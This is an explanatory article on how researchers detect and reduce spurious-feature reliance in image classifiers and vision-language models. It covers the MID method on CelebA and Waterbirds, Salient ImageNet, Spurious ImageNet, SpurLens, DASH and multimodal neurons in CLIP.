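If the features agree in 95% of cases, 2ρ − 1 is 0.9. With B = 1, ordinary examples score 1.9 and counter-spurious ones score 0.1, barely on the correct side. With B = 1.5, they score about 3.0 and −1.0, so the classifier misclassifies every counter-spurious example. Where these examples fall depends on how often the spurious feature accompanies the class and how strongly it registers. Real features are rarely this simple, but the result shows that the invented weights above aren't a special case.

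### From mid-range photographs to a new last layer

CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair. Waterbirds consists of birds that its makers cut out of photographs and placed on land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training sets contain these groups:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
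|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

In Waterbirds, each background strongly suggests one class. The bias in CelebA differs because 94% of blond people are women, but only 24% of women are blond. Dark-haired women are strictly counter-spurious examples for "blond", but unlike blond men, who are rare, they are the largest group, so the network was trained on many photographs of them.

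O'Mahony and colleagues call their method MID, for "Modifying with Intercept Data". The intercept is the point where a plot of the sorted logits crosses zero. For CelebA, the procedure went as follows:

1. **Select mid-range examples.** The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the training set in the standard way and took 2,000 training images near the zero point of each of the two output neurons. This gave 3,839 different images.

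2. **Check the labels.** They asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, "Is this person blonde?" BLIP disagreed with the label on 1,679 images. The researchers removed these, which left 2,160.

3. **Cluster.** They grouped the remaining images with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, using the activations in the second-to-last layer. They started with two clusters and increased the number until a pattern emerged, which happened at three.

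4. **Inspect.** A person looked at 50 images from each cluster. One cluster contained odd lighting and other unusual images, and another contained women with hair between blond and brown, or auburn. The remaining cluster held many blond men and some blond women, and the researchers summarised it as masculine features, such as a larger chin, with short or tightly tied hair.

5. **Retrain the last layer.** They judged that the network had no good excuse for being unsure about the cluster with masculine features. They kept the earlier layers fixed and fitted a new last layer using images from this cluster, plus random training images so that the network wouldn't forget the majority groups. A penalty on the weights encouraged the new layer to drop features it didn't need.

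The last step relies on earlier findings that networks usually learn the core feature even when their outputs depend on a spurious one. For the invented logit, retraining changes the weights of 3 and 2 but not the earlier layers that compute the two features.

The 3,839 images selected in step 1 were 2.4% of the training set but included 1,137 of the network's 2,063 training errors, or 55%. Only 161 images were selected for both neurons. If each logit had been the negative of the other, the two selections would have overlapped almost completely, so zero on either neuron can't have been exactly the decision boundary, though it was evidently close enough to be useful for finding errors.

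The label check is harder to assess. It removed 44% of the selected images, some plainly mislabelled and others with debatable hair colour. If BLIP also associates blond hair with women, it would tend to dispute correct labels on blond men and remove the examples the method needs. Many blond men remained after filtering. Comparing the disputed labels for men and women, and checking a sample by hand, would show whether the filter had this bias.

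The researchers also clustered the whole training set without step 1. Those clusters differed in features such as background, hair colour and hair length, and none revealed a pattern involving gender. Selecting the mid-range first removes most of the majority images that otherwise hide the blond men. For Waterbirds, the researchers report the accuracy after retraining but describe the clusters in less detail, so it is less clear what the person inspecting them saw.

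### Gains for the worst group and the cost elsewhere

The researchers compared MID with standard training and several other methods, including these two:

- GEORGE clusters the entire training set to guess the groups, then trains a classifier to do well on all of them.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, which requires group labels.

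| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.8% | 95.4% | 68.4% | 98.1% |
| GEORGE | 53.7% | 94.6% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| MID | 85.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| DFR, with group labels | 80.7% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 97.0% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 19.4 points and mean accuracy fell by only 0.8. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 37.7 points and mean accuracy fell by 4.5. The mean weights each group by its share of the training set, where about 85 in every 10,000 photographs show blond men. If blond men were the worst group, as their rarity suggests, the classifier would label about 41 of those 85 correctly with standard training and at least 73 with MID. Errors across all 10,000 photographs would roughly double, from 460 to 910. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much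 it matters that the classifier works about equally well for everyone.

MID beats GEORGE by 32 points on CelebA and 12 on Waterbirds, and neither method uses group labels. But a person inspected MID's clusters and chose one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of selecting mid-range examples. The choice of cluster mattered, because when the researchers retrained on randomly chosen clusters, performance didn't always improve and sometimes got worse. For example, retraining on the cluster of in-between hair colours didn't help.

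The researchers describe DFR as an upper bound for their method, yet MID exceeds it by 4.8 points on CelebA, so equal group sizes evidently don't guarantee the best result. The paper gives no error bars for these accuracies, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### How well uncertainty picks out counter-spurious examples

Several other studies provide evidence on whether uncertain or difficult examples tend to be counter-spurious. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested scores used to choose small training sets. One score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, so selecting high-entropy examples is similar to selecting mid-range logits. Another, EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities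 and the correct label. Both scores identified counter-spurious examples substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison, including Waterbirds.

Training on the hardest images gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on random ones on Waterbirds, but lower on CelebA. The researchers trained classifiers on the 40% of images with the highest EL2N scores (the hardest), the 40% with the lowest (the easiest), or a random 40%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% for the hardest images, 58.2% for random ones and 30.2% for the easiest. On CelebA, it was 38.3% for the hardest, 58.9% for random ones and 79.0% for the easiest.

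A shortage of blond men probably doesn't explain the CelebA result. Half of a 40% sample is about 32,500 images, but the training set has only 24,267 blond photographs. The researchers made the classes as equal in size as they could, so every blond man should have been in all three samples, and only the non-blond images should have differed. The hardest non-blond images would include people with light brown hair and blond people mislabelled as non-blond. Training on many such images could easily push a classifier towards predicting "non-blond" in doubtful cases.

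High EL2N scores and mid-range logits also identify somewhat different images. With two classes, a photograph scores 0.71 if the network assigns equal probability to each, while a confident error scores up to 1.41. The highest-scoring images are therefore mostly confident errors, and mislabelled photographs are common among them. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that difficulty scores tend to be high for mislabelled examples, which is a good reason for MID to include a label check before retraining.

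In an earlier study, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) compared uncertainty with a method that looks for a consistent pattern in a model's errors. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a version of CelebA where most old people were men and most young people were women. They fitted a linear classifier to predict which held-out photographs the network would get wrong, using representations from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the photographs that this classifier flagged as errors. Ranking photographs by the network's own confidence found these two groups less reliably.

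Jain and colleagues also warn that a network may memorise rare training examples, so that its representations of them differ from those of similar people in new photographs. This could affect MID too, because it uses training images. A network that has memorised a blond man's label might give his photograph a logit far from zero and still misclassify new photographs of other blond men. Using held-out photographs would avoid this, although a held-out set might contain few blond men.

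A group's distance to the boundary, at least when measured by its closest example, is also a poor guide to which group has the lowest accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) correlated the distance of each group's closest correctly classified example with the group's test accuracy. The correlations were about 0.28 for the Waterbirds groups, about 0.5 for the CelebA groups and close to zero for a dataset of online comments. This doesn't contradict the mid-range argument, because one extreme example is weak evidence of where the rest of its group lies, but it does mean a reader shouldn't judge a group by its closest photograph.

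All this concerns output neurons, whose classes are known in advance. O'Mahony and colleagues leave the middle range of hidden neurons, where zero doesn't mark a choice between two named classes, to future work. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) offers some evidence that activation levels matter in hidden neurons too. In a text classifier built on the language model BERT, masking whole neurons reduced confidence in one class by 70.2 points, and masking only a range of their activations reduced it by 69.8. Masking whole neurons also lowered confidence in the other classes by 1.4 points, while masking the range left it almost unchanged. This suggests that information about a class can occupy a limited part of a neuron's range, but the experiment didn't look for dataset bias.

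### Whether a person would have found the bias

O'Mahony and colleagues take MID's success as evidence that looking at non-maximal activations is useful. The results support this for choosing retraining data, but they are much weaker evidence that a person would discover an unknown bias this way, because the researchers already knew about all three biases. They had planted one themselves, and CelebA and Waterbirds are standard benchmarks because they contain the other two.

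Already knowing that gender is the suspected cause could affect how someone describes a cluster. The important CelebA cluster contained women as well as men, and many of them had short or tied-back hair. Someone not thinking about gender might have concluded that the network makes more errors when little hair is visible. If gender matters, the network should make more errors on long-haired blond men than on long-haired blond women. If the amount of visible hair matters, it should make more errors on short-haired blond women than on long-haired ones. Both could be true, and testing the network on a few hundred photographs of each kind would help to separate the two effects.

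Increasing the number of clusters until a pattern emerges makes a false discovery more likely, because k-means will divide any set of images into clusters and people can usually find something to say about each one. The researchers repeated the analysis with four clusters and found much the same groups, except that the cluster of unusual images roughly split in two. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stronger check would be to run the same procedure on a network trained without the bias and see how often the inspectors still report a pattern.

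The accuracy gain doesn't show that anyone understood the bias either, because retraining can work without that understanding. Hill and colleagues separately varied the balance between minority and majority groups in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining tended to help only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it gave no significant gain when the imbalance was the same. Retraining on a cluster with an unusually large share of blond men should therefore improve the classifier even if the person who picked the cluster thought it was about short hair.

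The choice of images within each group matters as well as the balance between groups. When Dharmasiri and colleagues built small training sets with the same number of images from each group, choosing the hardest images in each group gave worse results than choosing at random. A person who removes mislabelled or very unclear photographs may therefore improve the retraining data, again without identifying the spurious feature.

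Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, skips the inspection. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether a fully trained network's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in the two minority groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar attributes the difference to memorisation, reasoning that a prediction is more fragile when the network has fitted the image individually than when a shared rule covers it.

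Closeness to the boundary could produce the same effect. With the first set of invented weights, a blur that weakens the core feature by a quarter lowers the score for a waterbird on land from 0.5 to −0.25, which changes the classifier's answer. The same blur lowers the score for a waterbird on water from 2.5 to 1.75, but the answer stays the same.

The blur test flagged 462 images, of which 169, or 37%, belonged to a minority group. Kumar then retrained the network with flagged and unflagged images appearing equally often in each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. These figures come from a single training run on one dataset, but the gain didn't require anyone to look at the flagged photographs or notice that the backgrounds were the problem.

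## ImageNet classes recognised by their backgrounds

Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, and researchers already knew which spurious features to look for. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training photographs in each, and for most of them nobody had listed the likely spurious features. Two research groups therefore systematically inspected examples of hidden features, class by class. They tested the resulting patterns by adding noise to parts of photographs, comparing photographs within a class, and collecting new photographs that show the suspected background without the object.

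### Judging a neuron from five photographs

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, whose 2,048 neurons feed directly into the logits. They chose an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to mislead it, because the neurons of such networks often respond to patterns people can recognise.

People reviewed only the five neurons that contributed most, on average, to each class's logit, because reviewing every neuron for every class would have taken far too long. A neuron's average contribution is its mean activation over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by its weight in the logit. This ranking drops neurons that respond to something in the photographs but barely affect the logit. An earlier method picked neurons whose activation predicts the network's errors. That method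 fails when the network uses a spurious feature to label every photograph in a class correctly, because there are no errors to predict.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each neuron from its five top examples. Each example came with a heatmap showing where the neuron was active and a copy that an optimiser had altered to excite the neuron further. The altered copy sometimes clarified an ambiguous heatmap. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy exaggerated only the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They decided whether the neuron's focus was the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and it counted as spurious if most of them placed its focus outside the main object.

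The workers judged 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes, and found 160 spurious ones across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher in the ranking, so checking more neurons per class would probably have turned up more.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes with the help of 137 workers. This brought the total to 5,000 class-neuron pairs, of which 630, across 357 classes, were labelled spurious. Each pair has its own label because a neuron's role can vary by class. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

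Some of the majorities were narrow. For one neuron in the class "Alpine ibex", two workers chose the animal, two chose the background and one chose a separate object, the mountain, so the neuron counts as spurious by three votes to two. A neuron that responds to both the animal and the mountain could easily produce this split, and either label would then be partly wrong.

Five top examples are also a narrow basis for a label. To test whether the labels held for lower-ranked images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs that most activated each spurious neuron within its class, about the top 5%. They asked workers to compare the highest five with the lowest five, and in 152 of 160 cases most workers saw the same focus in both. Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version on the top 20% for all 5,000 pairs, and 95% passed. The labels therefore seem reliable for the top fifth of each class,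 but neither check covers the rest.

To find out whether classifiers use these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of each photograph that the heatmap highlighted. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of a set of photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. These results suggest that this network, at least, relies on spurious features such as water to recognise drakes.

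The result was less clear for ImageNet as a whole. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in at least one core region. This criterion is lenient because it allows a comparison between the spurious region where noise did the most damage and the core region where it did the least. Across classes, noise in core and spurious regions lowered accuracy by about the same amount for all four networks tested. Wang and colleagues add that noisy patches make photographs unlike a network's usual inputs, that the results change with the strength of the noise, and that some networks tolerate noise because their training included it.

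### Otters in water and otters on land

Wang and colleagues avoided the need for noise by using photographs already in ImageNet. For each photograph, they took the activation of every neuron judged spurious for its class, subtracted that neuron's class average, divided by its standard deviation within the class, and averaged the results. They call this average the photograph's spuriosity. If "otter" had two spurious neurons, an otter photograph one standard deviation above average on one and two below on the other would have a spuriosity of −0.5.

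Sorting the otter photographs by spuriosity puts otters in rippling water at the high end and otters on land at the low end. The sorted list resembles a dataset distribution for a single class, so an imbalance between classes cannot distort it. It also groups the counter-spurious examples at the low end, whereas in a full dataset distribution they are mixed with ambiguous and mislabelled photographs at mid-range logits.

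The researchers call the accuracy gap the spurious gap. For each class, it is a network's accuracy on the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Each group of ten is a fifth of the class's 50 validation photographs. A network that recognises nine of the ten swimming otters and six of the ten on land has a gap of 30 points.

The researchers measured the gap for 89 networks, including ordinary image classifiers, networks trained without labels, and several versions of CLIP. Averaged over the 357 classes with at least one spurious neuron, every network did 10 to 30 points worse at the low end. All the neurons came from one adversarially trained network, so the shared weakness suggests that the features matter well beyond that network.

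The gap's variance between classes was 3.1 times its variance between networks, and classes with a large gap in one network tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network's training data affects this bias far more than how the network is trained. That is plausible, but part of the agreement may come from the test itself. If accuracy is around 75% at both ends, chance differences between two groups of ten photographs could move a class's gap by about 19 points. All 89 networks were tested on the same 20 photographs per class, so the same chance differences affected them all. This hardly changes an average over 357 classes, but it could inflate both the variation between classes and the correlation between networks. Measuring the gaps on a second set of photographs would show by how much.

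Training method may also matter. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that three networks with the same architecture, trained in different ways, rely to different degrees on regions outside the labelled object.

In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, so the networks did better without the spurious feature. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, because each was measured on few photographs, but the gap for "car wheel" is too large for that. Accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs where car bodies were most visible. Car bodies appear with wheels but are also a core feature of several other ImageNet classes, so the networks tended to name the car instead of the wheel. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features were also core features of some other class. A network predicted to fail when a familiar background is missing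 may therefore do better without it.

It is debatable whether such answers are errors. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity photographs contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. The high-spuriosity photographs in these classes are better evidence of faulty labels than of a faulty network.

To reduce the bias, the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of five networks on the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap. Training on photographs that the network had misclassified narrowed it only slightly and lowered accuracy more, perhaps because many of those photographs had bad labels.

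The researchers stopped training once the gap fell below five points, so the small final gap partly reflects their stopping rule. The modest loss of accuracy is more informative. Some of the narrowing also came from lower accuracy at the high end, where the retrained networks did far worse than those trained on random photographs. A user who mostly photographs otters in water might prefer the original network.

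The same approach works on other datasets without further adversarial training. Wang and colleagues kept the ImageNet network's neurons and fitted a new last layer to CelebA. Some neurons that mattered for hair colour focused on faces, and the people in their top examples appeared to be of a different race from those in their bottom examples. The researchers suspect that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin. The examples therefore suggested a possible bias beyond gender, the known spurious feature in CelebA. Comparing error rates for blond people with lighter and darker skin would test for it.

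### Whether the low end is just harder

An otter on land may also be further from the camera, half hidden by grass or photographed in poor light. Accuracy could then be lower on the photographs with low activation even in a network that ignores water. A neuron labelled spurious can make this problem worse if it also responds a little to the animal, because the photographs that activate it least will then include those in which the animal is hard to see.

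Difficulty doesn't explain every class. The high-spuriosity photographs of lighters show flames in the dark, while the lighters in the low-spuriosity photographs are much easier for a person to make out. The success of retraining on low-spuriosity photographs is weaker evidence against this explanation, because training on difficult photographs might help with other difficult photographs, whatever made them difficult. A better control would be to compare otters matched for size and visibility.

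Another approach is to remove the otter. There are four possible combinations of object and background:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| **Otter** | High end of the ranking | Low end, where the predicted failure is to miss the otter |
| **No otter** | The predicted failure is to answer "otter" | A control, where "otter" should be rare |

The accuracy gap compares the two cells in the top row. The images in the bottom row contain no otter, so an answer of "otter" there can't be due to an animal that is too small or too dark to recognise. Also, if the images were simply hard to classify, the wrong answers would probably be spread over many of the 1,000 classes, whereas under the failure hypothesis they should fall in one class chosen in advance.

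This answers the objection only in part. A network that labels every river "otter" might still recognise otters on land, so photographs without the object cannot show that the errors at the low end come from missing water. An ordinary classifier also has to choose one of its classes. If none of them fits a photograph of an empty river, "otter" may be a sensible guess that a person with the same list might also make.

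### From a bird feeder to "hummingbird"

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features strong enough to produce a class label when the object is absent. They examined combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, using principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons' contributions to a class's logit that vary most among the training photographs of that class. The logit is exactly the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant, so each component, like a neuron, has example images and an effect on the model's answer.

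The researchers again used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They made a feature visualization, starting from plain grey, for each of the 128 components that varied most, and kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If an image shows a background and the network still confidently assigns it to the class, that background may be enough to produce the label.

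One researcher then looked at the synthetic image, the top five training photographs and their heatmaps for each of the ten components. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the image and the photographs all showed something other than the class object and the heatmaps mostly fell outside that object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person checked only the marked components, so this step could not recover any that the first had missed.

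The hummingbird class is an example of the full procedure. The second component for this class had bird feeders in its top photographs, and the synthetic image contained a feeder but no bird. The researchers checked the training set and found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. They hypothesised that a classifier would label an image of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird".

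To find suitable photographs, the researchers sorted the nine million images in OpenImages, a separate public collection, by how strongly they activated the component. From the top 625 that their network labelled "hummingbird", they kept those that contained no hummingbird but that three other classifiers also labelled "hummingbird". Many of the 77 remaining photographs showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers searched Flickr for more. Feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, and the component evidently responded to both. The description "bird feeder" fitted its top training photographs but was too narrow for the component itself.

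The researchers selected the 77 photographs because each one fooled four classifiers. For a fairer test, they collected ten photographs of feeders without using any network or component to choose them. The adversarially trained network labelled six of the ten "hummingbird", and the average probability it gave that label across all ten was 57%. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% would be high for photographs without a hummingbird. Two similar tests gave seven out of ten for "flagpole" on photographs of US flags without a pole, and eight out of ten for "gondola" on photographs of buildings and canals without a boat.

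The researchers also switched the component off by removing its contribution from the logit whenever that contribution was positive. The network then labelled three of the ten feeders "hummingbird", down from six, and the average probability fell to 13%. The component therefore causes many of these errors, although something else in the photographs must cause the remaining three. For the flags, the number of errors fell from seven to zero.

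Bird feeders are not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network had no correct label for the feeder. But two of the selected photographs show bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers labelled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. Many fountains with a jet of water also received the label "fireboat", even though "fountain" was available. Jets of water are more common in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains.

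The earlier studies read the top five neurons per class and did not find the feeder. Of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues went on to test, 46 had no spurious neuron in the earlier annotations. One reason is that several of a class's top neurons often have nearly the same examples. For "badger", three of the five had exactly the same top five photographs, so looking at the second and third added nothing. Components overlap less because each must be at right angles to the others. But the two methods also used different networks, and the component method covered ten components per class while the neuron method covered five neurons, so the difference in what they found isn't entirely due to using components.

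### How often classifiers still name the class

The researchers built Spurious ImageNet by choosing one spurious component for each of 100 classes and collecting 75 photographs per class, 7,500 in all. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it contained the spurious feature and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers predicted the class.

The selection rule limits what we can conclude from error rates on this set. Every photograph had to make at least two of the four classifiers name the class, so their average error rate is at least 50%. Other classifiers have no guaranteed minimum, but these photographs are still much more misleading than a random sample of feeders, flags or canals would be.

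The paper reports only class-by-class figures for how often photographs without the object still receive its label. A ConvNeXt-L, a strong classifier pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, labelled 71% or 76% of photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill" (the paper gives both figures). For "puck", the figure was 100%. The researchers believe the network learned to recognise hockey players and the edge of the rink instead, because pucks in the training photographs are very small, if visible at all.

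The researchers report the AUC for all 100 classes together. The AUC is the chance that a classifier assigns the class a higher probability on a random test photograph containing the object than on a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature should score close to 1.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with spurious components removed |
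|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The network in which the researchers found the features depends on them most. Its AUC for "flagpole" was 0.279, so a flag without a pole outscored a flagpole in about 72% of comparisons. Removing the spurious component raised the AUC to 0.819. The three tests on unselected photographs also used this network, and most modern classifiers would probably have lower error rates on them.

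Training first on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, helped both of the other networks. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Eucalyptus is a spurious feature for "koala", and a network with these classes can label it as eucalyptus instead. The extra classes don't fully explain the improvement, because the ViT-B lost them when it was retrained on the usual 1,000 classes, and its AUC fell only from 0.931 to 0.917. It seems to have learned to tell many of the objects from their surroundings, and to have mostly kept that ability.

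A classifier can have a high AUC for a class and still make many errors. The ConvNeXt-L that labelled about three quarters of the handwriting photographs "quill" had an AUC of 0.93 for that class. AUC measures only how often real quills get a higher "quill" probability than the handwriting photographs, and they usually did. Estimating how often a classifier will be wrong requires its error rate, preferably on photographs selected without using any classifier.

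### Models that can answer "no"

Vision-language models take a photograph and a question about it. A model can answer "no" when asked whether a photograph contains a hummingbird, so the lack of a correct class to choose cannot explain a wrong "yes".

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked five of these models about objects in ImageNet photographs, including the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. GPT-4 proposed up to 32 objects or backgrounds that might accompany each class. An object detector then ranked the photographs by how clearly each of these cues was present, and the researchers compared the 50 highest with the 50 lowest. They did this separately for photographs with and without the object, which fills all four cells of the otter table. These are the average shares of "yes" answers for the 100 classes:

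| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The newest of these, Qwen3.5 (released in February 2026), missed the object in about 17% of photographs without the cue, compared with 3% of those with it. On Hard ImageNet, a set of classes with especially strong spurious features, it answered "yes" for 98.0% of objects with the cue and 88.2% of those without it.

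These differences are somewhat too large, because the researchers tried many cues for each class and kept the one with the largest gap. If a model recognised 90% of objects whether or not a cue was present, the gap for one cue would vary by about six points by chance, with 50 photographs at each end. The largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and report a real effect, but the smaller recognition gaps could be mostly due to selection. The gaps in wrong "yes" answers are harder to explain by selection. If the true rate were 1%, the largest of 20 gaps would average about four points, while the observed gaps range from about 5 to 17.

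The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, since each model has its own set of cues. Qwen3.5's larger gap is therefore not good evidence that it is worse than the older Qwen2-VL.

Warning a model about the cue didn't help much. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL recognised 91.9% of objects pictured without the cue when asked an ordinary question, and 88.9% when the question named the strongest spurious feature. The researchers also fitted simple classifiers to the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns a photograph into numbers for the language model. These classifiers had an average gap of about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's, so at least some of the bias is probably already in the encoder's output.

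In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), three of the researchers behind Spurious ImageNet, looked for photographs that show a cue without the object on a much larger scale. They searched several billion web images for photographs in which a model wrongly reports one of 380 objects, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, and found more than 950,000 for three models. In a sample of 3,800, people judged that 5.2% did contain the object and that another 7.8% were unclear, so most of the apparent errors were real.

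The researchers then built a benchmark from photographs that had fooled two other models and that two people had checked. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in about 23% of the photographs that didn't contain it, and PaliGemma 2, a smaller model, did so in about 59%. These rates are high partly because of this selection, and PaliGemma 2's rate was under 3% on an older benchmark without it. Making a model larger may not be enough to fix the problem. Qwen2-VL with a 72-billion-parameter language model was fooled by 18% of misleading photographs found for other models, and the version with a 7-billion-parameter language model was fooled by 19%.

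Augustin and colleagues also compared two ways of finding misleading photographs, which gives some idea of what examining a model adds to guessing. The first method started from a language model's guesses about which scenes might be confusing. The second altered synthetic images until the vision-language model reported the object and a separate detector did not, then looked for similar real photographs. For PaliGemma, the guesses led to 1,892 groups of similar photographs and the altered images to 3,895. The guesses produced sensible associations, such as mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a bird that lives on them. The altered images also led to photographs of beads that PaliGemma misidentified as a leopard. The beads had no leopard pattern, but the researchers note that "leopard beads" exist and may be the source of the association.

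## CLIP neurons that respond to written words

PaliGemma may have mistaken beads for a leopard because of a name. Any model that learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes can make this kind of mistake. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, is an early example of such a model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined what activates CLIP's neurons and found that many respond both to a thing and to its written name. They correctly predicted that a handwritten label could make CLIP misidentify an object. They also found neurons that link religions and regions with terrorism or immigration. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't count how often those subjects appear together in it.

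### Learning from captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. As the textbook *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text using cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

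A user can sort photographs into classes with CLIP by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then picks the caption closest to each photograph. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, calls this zero-shot prediction because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Reading helps an encoder match images to captions, although it isn't an explicit goal of this training. If a photograph shows a sign with the word "bakery" and the caption mentions a bakery, an encoder that recognises the letters can match the two without recognising any bread.

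Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They checked 50 neurons from its last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. One of the interpretable neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and the written word "spider".

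### A Donald Trump neuron at different levels

Every CLIP model the researchers examined has a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. They studied it much as the Circuits researchers had studied the curve neuron, taking a fixed number of images from each equal-width activation bin and using a labeller who couldn't see the activations. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data, and the researchers had to check millions of them to fill the most extreme bins. The labeller chose categories and sorted about 650 images into them, and the researchers plotted each category's share of the images at each activation level.

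The plot shows activation in standard deviations from zero because the raw numbers have an arbitrary scale. Neuron activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, in which a value 30 standard deviations out would practically never occur.

| Activation | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Above 30 standard deviations | More than 90% relate to Trump, including caricatures and campaign slogans |
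| Positive but weaker | People who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon |
| Most negative | Musicians such as Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists, rainbow flags |

The link between negative activations and images about black and gay rights surprised the researchers, but it rested on only four images. They therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at the activations. These images had activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, with the clearest symbols, such as rainbow flags, at −4 or below. This makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't explain the inhibition. Captions for such images may rarely mention Trump, in which case the inhibition would help CLIP reject captions that do.

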